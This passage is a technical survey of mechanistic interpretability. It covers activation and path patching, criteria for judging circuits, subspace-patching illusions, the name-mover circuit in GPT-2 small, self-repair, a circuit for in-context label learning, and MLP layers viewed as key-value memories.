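The two tests give different results in both cases because they measure different things. Noising shows whether A is necessary when everything else works, and denoising shows whether A is enough when everything else is broken. "Responsible" could mean either, so a claim that a head is responsible is incomplete unless it states which test was used. Heads that duplicate each other's work, including backup heads that take over when others fail, behave like the OR gate. An induction head and its previous-token head are closer to the AND gate.

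A search that tests components one at a time can miss one of a gate's two inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an AND gate with inputs A and B, tested by denoising. Restoring A alone changes nothing, so the search drops A from the circuit but leaves it restored. Restoring B then brings the behaviour back, so the search keeps only B. If it tested B first, it would keep only A. Noising has the same problem with an OR gate.

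Comparing the results of both searches solves part of this problem. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) labels a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. In an ADDER, the components' contributions add up. Additive contributions would give the same normalised effect under noising and denoising, so the 0.8 and 0.3 above show that the head interacts with other components.

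Noising and denoising can identify different components when one layer builds on another. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the completion. Denoising restores it only at the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects the head's output. Successful denoising therefore identifies a point that all the necessary information passes through, but it can miss everything before that point.

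### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes a component's output for every later component that reads it. Suppose patching head A changes the answer, and head B reads from A. A may act only through B, or it may affect the answer directly while B strengthens or weakens the effect. Patching A as a whole gives the same result in both cases, so it doesn't show which one holds.

Path patching changes A's output only along chosen routes. To test the connection from A to B's query, Wang and colleagues' method works as follows:

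1. Run the original and the altered prompt and save the outputs of all heads.
2. Run the original prompt again with A's output from the altered prompt, hold every other head at its original output, and record the query that B would now compute.
3. Run the original prompt once more, change only B's query to the recorded one, and let all later layers recompute.

If the logit difference falls, A contributes to it through B's query. Using the logits as the target instead of B measures A's direct effect. The MLP layers recompute in step 2, so this direct effect includes paths that pass through MLP layers but not through other heads. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to any number of paths in an arbitrary computational graph.

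### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Testing heads one by one produces a list of candidates. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging the proposed circuit as a whole. Here $C\setminus K$ is the circuit with a set of its components $K$ also removed, and $M\setminus K$ is the full model without $K$.

- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The circuit performs about as well as the model.
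- **Completeness:** $|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$ is small for every $K \subseteq C$. The circuit and the model also respond alike to damage.
- **Minimality:** for every component $v$ in $C$, there is some $K \subseteq C\setminus\{v\}$ for which $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)|$ is large. Each component makes a difference in at least one situation.

The OR gate shows why completeness and minimality refer to sets. Let $F$ be 3 if head A or head B works and 0 otherwise, and let D be a head that does nothing.

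| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes |
| A and B | yes | yes | yes |
| A, B and D | yes | yes | no |

The circuit with only A scores 3, like the model. But removing A leaves the circuit at 0 and the model at 3, because the model still has B. In the circuit with both A and B, removing A alone changes nothing. If $K$ contains B, however, removing A once the components in $K$ are removed takes the score from 3 to 0, so A passes. Removing D has no effect for any choice of $K$.

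A minimal circuit in this sense need not be the smallest faithful one, since A alone is smaller than A and B. Completeness is also impossible to check in full for a circuit of realistic size. The circuit Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads, which form about 67 million subsets even if only whole heads are removed. Wang and colleagues tested random subsets, whole groups of similar heads, and subsets chosen by a greedy search to maximize the mismatch.

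Heads that lower the right answer's logit complicate measurements of faithfulness. If a circuit omits one head that contributes 1 to the logit difference and another that contributes −1, the omissions cancel out and the logit difference stays the same. A circuit that omits only the negative heads can outperform the full model. Comparing the whole output distribution would reveal some of these errors, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that it also picks up differences unrelated to the task.

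### Activations that the model never reaches

All these tests assume that the altered model still works as usual. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that a patch can easily produce activations that no input would produce. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper proves that this can happen with any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

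They also found displaced activations with three common methods, including patching along the average difference between two groups of prompts. Copying a head's whole output avoids part of the problem, because the head really produces that output. But the model may never have produced it together with the other activations, which come from a different prompt.

An activation can, however, be far from natural ones without causing harm. If the displacement $v$ from a natural activation $h$ lies in the null space of the next weight matrix $W$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$ and nothing later in the model changes. A displacement is harmful when it activates a pathway the model doesn't use on real inputs, because the output may then change exactly as the researcher predicted, but for a different reason. Grant and colleagues add that what counts as harm depends on the claim being tested. A displacement that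 leaves the answer unchanged can still mislead someone who wants to know what one intermediate layer does.

### The illusion in subspace patching

Makelov and colleagues had already constructed a harmful case of this kind. Instead of a component's whole activation, one can patch only its part along a direction $v$ of length 1, for example to find where a model stores a single feature. Patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

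$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + \big(v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B\big)\,v$$

In their toy network, take $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the unused unit $h_1$ with $h_2$, a unit that is always 0. If the inputs are 5 for A and 1 for B, the hidden activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Replacing B's component along $v$ with A's gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for A. The patch produces this output by using the difference in $h_1$ to change $h_2$. It leaves $h_3$, the only unit that normally carries the input to the output, at 1, even though the result makes $v$ appear to be where the network stores its input.

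There are many directions in MLP layers where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that encodes the position of the names in Wang and colleagues' task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect. They measured the fall in logit difference as a percentage of its original value, so a fall of 100% means the two names have equal logits.

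| Patch | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| One MLP layer, all neurons | −8% |
| Trained direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, while patching the entire layer slightly favoured the right answer. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a component of it that the layer's output weights map to zero. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check.

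Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a direction the model really uses will generally extend into the null space too, because nothing keeps natural activations out of it. For example, they apply the check to $h_3$ in the toy network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the direction keeps 20% of its effect and fails the check, even though the model really uses it.

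That figure depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale such directions to length 1, which makes the output 5, the full effect. But the illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the check cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here because rotating the hidden units would swap the two directions' roles. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

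Wu and colleagues' other main objection is to the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the trained direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A large relative fall in logit difference can also mean little if the model was almost undecided to begin with. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one that shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The two groups agree on more than the dispute suggests. In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, the MLP layers carried little or no information about name position, while a direction in the residual stream changed the answer as predicted in about 70% of cases. On either group's view, someone tracing a circuit may find a direction that works when patched but is in a layer that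 ordinarily contributes nothing.

Researchers can't easily measure how often patches succeed through the wrong mechanism, because nobody knows the right mechanism in advance. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each added unit stays at zero unless its input exceeds the highest value that any test prompt produces, so the models behave as before on those prompts. Researchers can then switch the units off to see whether a successful patch depended on them.

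Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect patches that worked through a hidden pathway. On a task with "he" and "she", these patches tended to be closer to natural activations than patches that worked legitimately. A better test keeps later neurons within their range in ordinary runs with the same answer and measures how much of the patch's effect disappears. This test worked well when a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

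Liu and Chen also applied this test to the unmodified models. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on subject–verb agreement, where the share was about 30% when they trained directions at the last token and excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Trained directions are probably the riskiest kind of patch, because the training rewards any route to the right answer. In the models whose hidden pathways visibly affected individual neurons, 81–100% of the successful patches using directions trained on the "he" and "she" task worked mainly through those pathways.

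## Two behaviours traced to groups of attention heads

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A person could solve this by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and giving the other. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads that do roughly the same thing, although other sets of components can also perform the task. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and an average probability of 49%. Researchers still use the task to try out new methods, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) did.

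The table lists the heads in the order they act. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. The last column gives the circuit's logit difference after removing the whole class, compared with 3.10 when nothing is removed.

| Class | Heads | Attends from → to | Writes | Logit difference without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" → first "John" | which token came before "went" | 1.31 |
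| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" → first "John" | where the first "John" is | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" → "went" | where the first "John" is | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" → second "John" | a signal to avoid "John" | 0.24 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" → "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" | 2.11 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" → "Mary" | a lower logit for "Mary" | 4.07 |
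| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | varies | mainly a higher logit for "Mary" once the name movers are gone | – |

### Tracing the answer back from the logits

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using path patching with sentences that contained three random names. They first measured each head's direct effect on the logits at the last token, "to". Patching the three name movers sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, 0.59 of these heads' attention went to the right name, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (correlation above 0.81).

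To check that the name mover heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position just after the first MLP layer and passed it through a head's OV circuit and the unembedding. The name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

A name mover can copy "John" as easily as "Mary", so earlier heads must direct its attention to "Mary". Wang and colleagues identified four such heads, the S-inhibition heads, by patching the paths into the name movers' queries. These heads give the second "John" 0.51 of their attention. When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John".

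The S-inhibition heads could be marking a name to avoid or a position to avoid. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the four heads' outputs with those the same heads produced on altered sentences. Swapping "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause, for example, reverses the position signal but leaves John as the name to avoid. Replacing every name with a random one keeps the position signal but makes the name signal useless. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

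| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both signals matter, and their effects roughly add up:

$$LD \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or reversed name. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal. It seems to encode the distance between the two "John"s, because patching from sentences with a longer opening left the logit difference unchanged.

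The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but output the position of the first. They must copy this position, through V-composition, from heads that have already written it at the second "John". Wang and colleagues traced the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values and found two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. The other three heads in these classes have less distinct attention patterns and act through the S-inhibition heads' keys. Changing only the position signal in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the names but not their positions had less than 8% of that effect.

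Induction heads would normally raise the logit of "went", the word that followed the first "John". In this circuit, however, later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the later heads do this.

### How well the circuit passes its own tests

In the faithfulness test, the circuit reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. Every head also passes the minimality test, though some have an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference.

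The circuit falls short on completeness. It responded much like the model when the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both. But their greedy search found sets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret most of them.

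They also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads. Its logit difference was within about 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's, so it would have been chosen on faithfulness alone. But it failed even the easier completeness tests.

The account covers only attention heads and leaves every MLP layer running. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them lowered the logit difference to −1.1. These layers therefore do something necessary that the circuit doesn't explain.

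The circuit suggested a way to make the model choose the wrong name. The circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, so repeating both names should disrupt it. Wang and colleagues therefore added a sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the part where John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit.

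### Backup heads and self-repair

Removing all three name movers from the full model lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads with the largest new direct effects and called them backup name movers. Four of them already behaved like weak name movers, and the rest had various other attention patterns. In the circuit alone, the same removal lowered the logit difference from 3.10 to 2.11, so these eight probably don't account for all of the compensation.

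Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours spare capacity. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

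In some cases a later attention layer helped make up for the loss by contributing more than before, as layer 20 did after the removal of layer 18. The late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the most likely token, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that had been raising it was removed. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

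In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect on ordinary text by removing single heads from models of several families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose after they removed a head that had been raising it.

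Part of this repair needs no other component to respond. The last normalisation divides the final vector by a scale $S$. Removing a head usually shrinks the vector, so the scale falls to a smaller value $S'$ and all the remaining contributions grow. If no other component changes, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where DE is the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. (The numbers are invented.) The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this effect.

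Because of self-repair, a small effect after ablation is weak evidence that a component was unimportant. McGrath and colleagues add that the network may compensate best for the removal of its most important components. Direct logit attribution avoids this problem because it measures the intact run.

Later layers also counteract earlier ones in some intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open-weight models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in the first two thirds of the network tended to add a vector that partly opposed the previous layer's (average cosine about −0.2). The correction grew and shrank with the earlier layer's output. Removing a layer from such a model should therefore also remove some of the next layer's correction, which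 would look like repair. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the backup name movers.

### Negative heads and copy suppression

The two negative name movers attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, and removing them raises the circuit's logit difference from 3.10 to 4.07. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads hedge against confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text and found a more general function.

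Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come next. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In general, the head suppresses a token if earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. On the name task, the name movers' prediction of "Mary" triggers this suppression, but the effect is too weak to change the answer. The label "negative name mover" therefore describes only one instance of what the head does. Luger and colleagues found a similar mismatch between heads' roles on narrow tasks and in ordinary text.

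The head's weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues passed each token in the vocabulary through the head's OV circuit. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that the circuit lowered most. To test the QK circuit, they used each token's unembedding vector as the query, as if the model were about to predict that token. For 95.7% of tokens, the best-matching key was the token's own.

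They then kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own logits. With everything else removed, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's output distribution. Such a complete account of a head over general text is rare, but it doesn't predict how strongly the head will act in a given context.

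Copy suppression also produces self-repair. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. The two negative heads account for 39% of the repair on the name task. Backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it and more once the name movers are gone. It is still unclear what they detect, because removing the direction for "Mary" from the name movers' output hardly affected most of them.

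Researchers also haven't settled why training produces heads that work against likely answers. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turned the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident, which fits the hedging idea. McDougall and colleagues caution that this could be a side effect of suppressing naive copying.

### A circuit for learning labels from examples

The second case involves larger models and a task that the prompt defines. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, all base models. A prompt has lines such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends -> foo", and ends with a new sentence and an arrow, such as "I would not go back to that place ->", which the model should complete with "bar". Nothing in training linked "bar" to complaints, but the answer, unlike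 "Cairo" in the earlier capitals example, is already in the prompt for the model to copy.

Gao and Gao describe the mechanism as a lookup. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, it works as follows:

1. About 20 writer heads in the middle layers attend from each label to the sentence before it and write the sentence's class, such as "complaint", into the label's residual stream.
2. At the final arrow, two heads in layers 22 and 23 write much of the information about the new sentence's class.
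3. About 90 reader heads, mostly in layers 21 to 29, compare this class with the class stored at each label and copy the labels that match.
4. Heads and MLP layers near the end turn the copied labels into logits, while about two dozen "brake" heads lower the logit of the most recent label.

The readers are in effect induction heads that match a class instead of a token. At each label token, their key weights read the class of the preceding sentence, and their value weights read the label.

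Gao and Gao used two experiments to separate the role of the keys from that of the values. In the label swap, they exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, which reverses the right answer. In the sentence swap, they kept the labels but replaced one example's sentence with a sentence from the other class. They then patched the keys or the values at the label tokens from the changed prompt into the original. The table gives the effects on the logit difference for the eight readers with the sharpest attention.

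| Change | Effect of the whole change | Readers' keys only | Readers' values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels swapped | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence swapped | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

As the account predicts, swapping labels acts through the values and swapping a sentence acts through the keys. Eight readers account for only part of either effect. Patching the values at the label tokens across all of layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the label swap's effect. When Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length as a control, the logit difference changed by only 0.08, so the answer depends on the class rather than the particular sentence.

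They also patched both keys and values at the label tokens in every layer, which reproduced the label swap exactly. They point out that this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one. The two prompts differ only at those tokens, so the keys and values there account for the whole difference in output.

### The gate and the brakes

If the model copied a label after every arrow, it would often be wrong. In Qwen, the lookup depends on whether any label has appeared twice. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six.

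A single direction in the residual stream at the final arrow carries the repetition signal, and Gao and Gao call it the gate. Sixteen duplicate-token heads in early layers, similar to those in the name circuit, detect repeated labels. Other heads then gather the result at the arrow. Removing the sixteen heads eliminated about half of the difference in the gate signal between prompts with repeated labels and prompts without them. The source of the other half is unknown.

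The gate works through the attention sink at the first token, which absorbs attention that the labels don't receive. Let $N$ be the number of labels and $n$ the number that match the new sentence's class. Matching labels get a score of $L$, other labels 0 and the sink $s$, and $r$ stands for the contribution of all other tokens. The share of attention on matching labels is then

$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + r + e^{s}}$$

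In an invented example with four labels, two of them matching, $L = 2$, $r = 0$ and a sink score of 4, the reader gives the matching labels about 0.21 of its attention. Lowering the sink score to 1 raises this to 0.76, although the match is no better. When Gao and Gao added the gate direction to prompts without repeated labels, the sink's score relative to the matching labels fell by 1.75 to 3.65 in three strong readers. The gate also affects the answer in other ways, since removing it from the queries of twenty readers took away only a quarter to a third of that effect.

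With constants fitted for each head, the formula predicted the attention on matching labels to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. On longer prompts, with eighteen examples instead of twelve, it overestimated this attention for more than 90% of heads, because each head divided a roughly fixed amount of attention among more labels.

Gao and Gao also trained small transformers on an artificial version of the task. When the training data made copying useless on prompts without repeated labels, a gate formed in all four runs that learned the task. No gate formed in the six runs with other data. This is good evidence for why a gate is worth learning, though the pretrained models were trained on much more varied data.

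The brake heads resemble the negative heads of GPT-2. Removing 24 of them from Qwen raised the logit difference by 1.39, nearly tripling it, while removing random heads raised it by 0.22. The brake heads seem to correct for the order of the labels. The reader heads attend more to recent labels, and without the brake heads the model favours whichever label came last.

### How much 79 and 189 heads retain

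Gao and Gao tested whether the named heads are enough by replacing the outputs of all other heads at the final arrow with outputs from another prompt. Their first set had 79 named heads, and they later added 110 that mattered when the labels were meaningful words such as "animal" and "food". The table gives the logit differences implied by their results.

| Heads kept at the arrow | Labels "foo" and "bar" | Rare invented words as labels |
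|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| 189 random heads | −0.09 | 0.16 |

The paper reports that 79 heads retain a share of about 60%. In this test, they retain 49% for "foo" and "bar" and 59% for the rare words. Replacing the other heads' outputs with averages gives 60% and 77%, respectively.

The 189 heads produce more than twice the whole model's logit difference. Gao and Gao take this as a sign that the circuit is complete in the layers where the mechanism operates, and they explain the excess by noting that the omitted heads, on balance, also reduce the logit difference. But a circuit that exceeds the model by this much is not faithful in Wang and colleagues' sense. The result shows that these heads are sufficient to retrieve the label, but not that they reproduce how strongly the model prefers it.

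The test also covers only half of the circuit, because Gao and Gao replaced heads only at the arrow. Every head still ran normally at the label tokens, where the writers act, so the evidence for the writers comes from the swaps. The result depends on the replacement used. With averages taken from ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random ones. An early version of the test used a badly matched prompt as the replacement, which made the 79 heads look better than the full model on "foo" and "bar". Gao and Gao found the mistake and report the corrected figures.

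The account doesn't explain how the model recognises a sentence's class. For rules such as whether a word has an even number of letters, the model forms no usable representation of the class, so the lookup doesn't start. The account also doesn't cover the meanings of the labels. When the labels were "animal" and "food", about half of Qwen's logit difference came from the meanings of those words rather than from the examples, and this half was produced largely outside the circuit. All the main tests used short sentences, and most had two classes and at most twelve examples.

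Without repeated labels, Llama still gave a label on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen, so Llama's gate is much weaker. Removing the duplicate-token heads weakened the gate signal in all three models, but the logit difference fell as predicted only in Qwen.

### A few heads or many

The name circuit uses 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads (18%), and the label circuit uses a similar share of Qwen's, 189 of 1,152 (16%). The name circuit relies more on a few heads than the label circuit does. Three name movers make most of the direct contribution to "Mary", and removing four S-inhibition heads from the circuit nearly eliminates the behaviour. In Qwen, removing any one reader lowered the logit difference by at most 0.09, while removing twenty together lowered it by 0.74. Gao and Gao therefore describe the readers, writers and brakes as populations, defined by the directions they read and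 write.

Their explanation is that a single head's output is too small. No head in Qwen directly contributes more than 0.2 to the logit difference, so an answer with a difference of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. Steps that require less output can be concentrated in a few heads, as with the two that write the new sentence's class. This argument gives only a minimum number of heads and doesn't explain why the model uses about ninety readers. If output strength were the only limit, amplifying a few readers should make up for the loss of the others. With the rare labels, removing seventeen of twenty readers lowered the logit difference by 0.89, and quadrupling the output of the remaining three recovered only about half of that, so the other readers must supply something these three lack.

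We can't tell from the two studies whether the larger model or the different task caused the wider spread. Within the Qwen3 family, the largest effect of a single reader fell from 22% of the logit difference at 0.6 billion parameters to 15% at 8 billion, so model size probably contributes.

Researchers can easily miss the effect of a group of heads when they test one head at a time. In Llama's upper layers, no single head changed the logit difference by more than 0.12, but removing the 24 heads that ranked highest as brakes raised it by 1.90. Removing 24 random heads raised it by only 0.12.

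## What MLP layers do and how they work with attention

The name circuit consists entirely of attention heads, yet removing the MLP layers together makes GPT-2 small assign a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one. An MLP layer works on one position at a time, so it can only transform information already at that position, including what attention has moved there. When models recall a fact, choose a later year or add two numbers, attention roughly does the moving and MLP layers do the transforming, though attention heads sometimes do more than move information.

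### An MLP layer as a sum over neurons

Let $k_n$ be row $n$ of $W_{\text{in}}$, $b_n$ the matching entry of $b_{\text{in}}$, and $v_n$ column $n$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. The formula for an MLP layer is then

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = b_{\text{out}} + \sum_n m_n\, v_n, \qquad m_n = g(k_n \cdot x + b_n)$$

Each neuron has an input direction $k_n$ that triggers it and an output direction $v_n$ that it adds to the residual stream, scaled by its activation $m_n$.

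The sum resembles an attention head, with $x$ as the query, the input directions as keys and the output directions as values. But a head computes its keys and values from the text, while an MLP layer's are fixed weights. Unlike attention weights, the activations also don't have to sum to one, so the layer can add hundreds of values or almost none. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), Vaswani and colleagues pointed out this resemblance in the original transformer paper.

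Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested whether a trained model's keys and values mean anything. Their model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons and was trained on Wikipedia articles. They collected the 25 training passages that most activated each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, then asked graduate students to find patterns shared by at least three of a neuron's passages. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, most patterns concerned wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, more of them concerned meaning, such as passages about television series.

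Geva and colleagues read the values by multiplying each output direction by the unembedding and comparing the top token with the word that followed the neuron's strongest passage. For one neuron, the top token was "part", which was also the next word in 92% of its 50 strongest passages. In the upper layers, the two tokens matched for only up to 3.5% of neurons, though this is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. They almost never matched in the first ten layers, where the logit lens is also less reliable.

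### Gated neurons

A gated neuron multiplies its responses to two input directions, $k_n$ and $u_n$:

$$m_n = g(k_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x)$$

Suppose $g$ is $\max(0, z)$. If the two dot products are 2 and 1.5, the neuron adds $3v_n$. If they are 2 and −1.5, it adds $-3v_n$, which lowers the logits that $3v_n$ would raise. If the first is negative, it adds nothing. A gated neuron therefore doesn't always promote the same continuation when its pattern appears.

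Gating also makes multiplication easy. Take two neurons with the same output direction, and let the second have both input directions reversed. If $y$ and $z$ are the first neuron's dot products, the two activations add up to

$$g(y)\,z + g(-y)(-z) = \big(g(y) - g(-y)\big)\,z = y\,z$$

This holds exactly for $\max(0, z)$, for GELU, and for SiLU, which Llama models use. An ungated layer can only approximate a product of two quantities by adding up the outputs of many neurons.

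### Objections to the word "memory"

One objection is that the key-value form says little about MLP layers in particular. Suppose that a linear layer computes $Wx$ and that each step of gradient descent adds $e_t x_t^{\top}$ to $W$, where $x_t$ is a training input and $e_t$ is the correction to the output. After training,

$$Wx = W_0 x + \sum_t e_t\,(x_t \cdot x)$$

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* points out that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be described as a set of keys and values, where the training inputs are the keys and the corrections are the values. An argument for calling MLP layers memories therefore has to be based on what their keys and values contain.

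In Geva and colleagues' model, a typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in an MLP layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron, so the layer was blending many values instead of retrieving one. When the layer's top token did match a neuron's, it was often a common word such as "the" or "of", which suggests that single neurons may store only very frequent continuations.

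Researchers also disagree about what counts as one memory. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the whole list of neuron activations as a single key, which $W_{\text{out}}$ maps to a value. On this view, a fact is spread over many neurons and each neuron contributes to many facts. Researchers separately dispute whether individual neurons are a good unit of analysis. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, both defend neurons as an alternative to features found by training a second network.

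### Recalling a fact

Meng and colleagues looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising that corrupts the prompt with random noise:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and gives "Seattle" a probability $P$. The researchers save all its activations.
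2. In the corrupted run, they add noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to $P_*$.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but reset one activation to its clean value and let the later layers recompute. The probability is now $P_r$.

The total effect of the noise is $P - P_*$, and the indirect effect of the activation is $P_r - P_*$. Across 1,000 facts, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of these points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

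To test whether the MLP layers were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at the subject's last token but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring an early layer then no longer helped the model recover the correct answer, but restoring a later one still did. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead had no comparable effect. They concluded that the middle MLP layers take in the subject's name and add stored properties of the subject, which attention later copies to the prompt's last token. They also conjectured that any one of these layers could store any fact.

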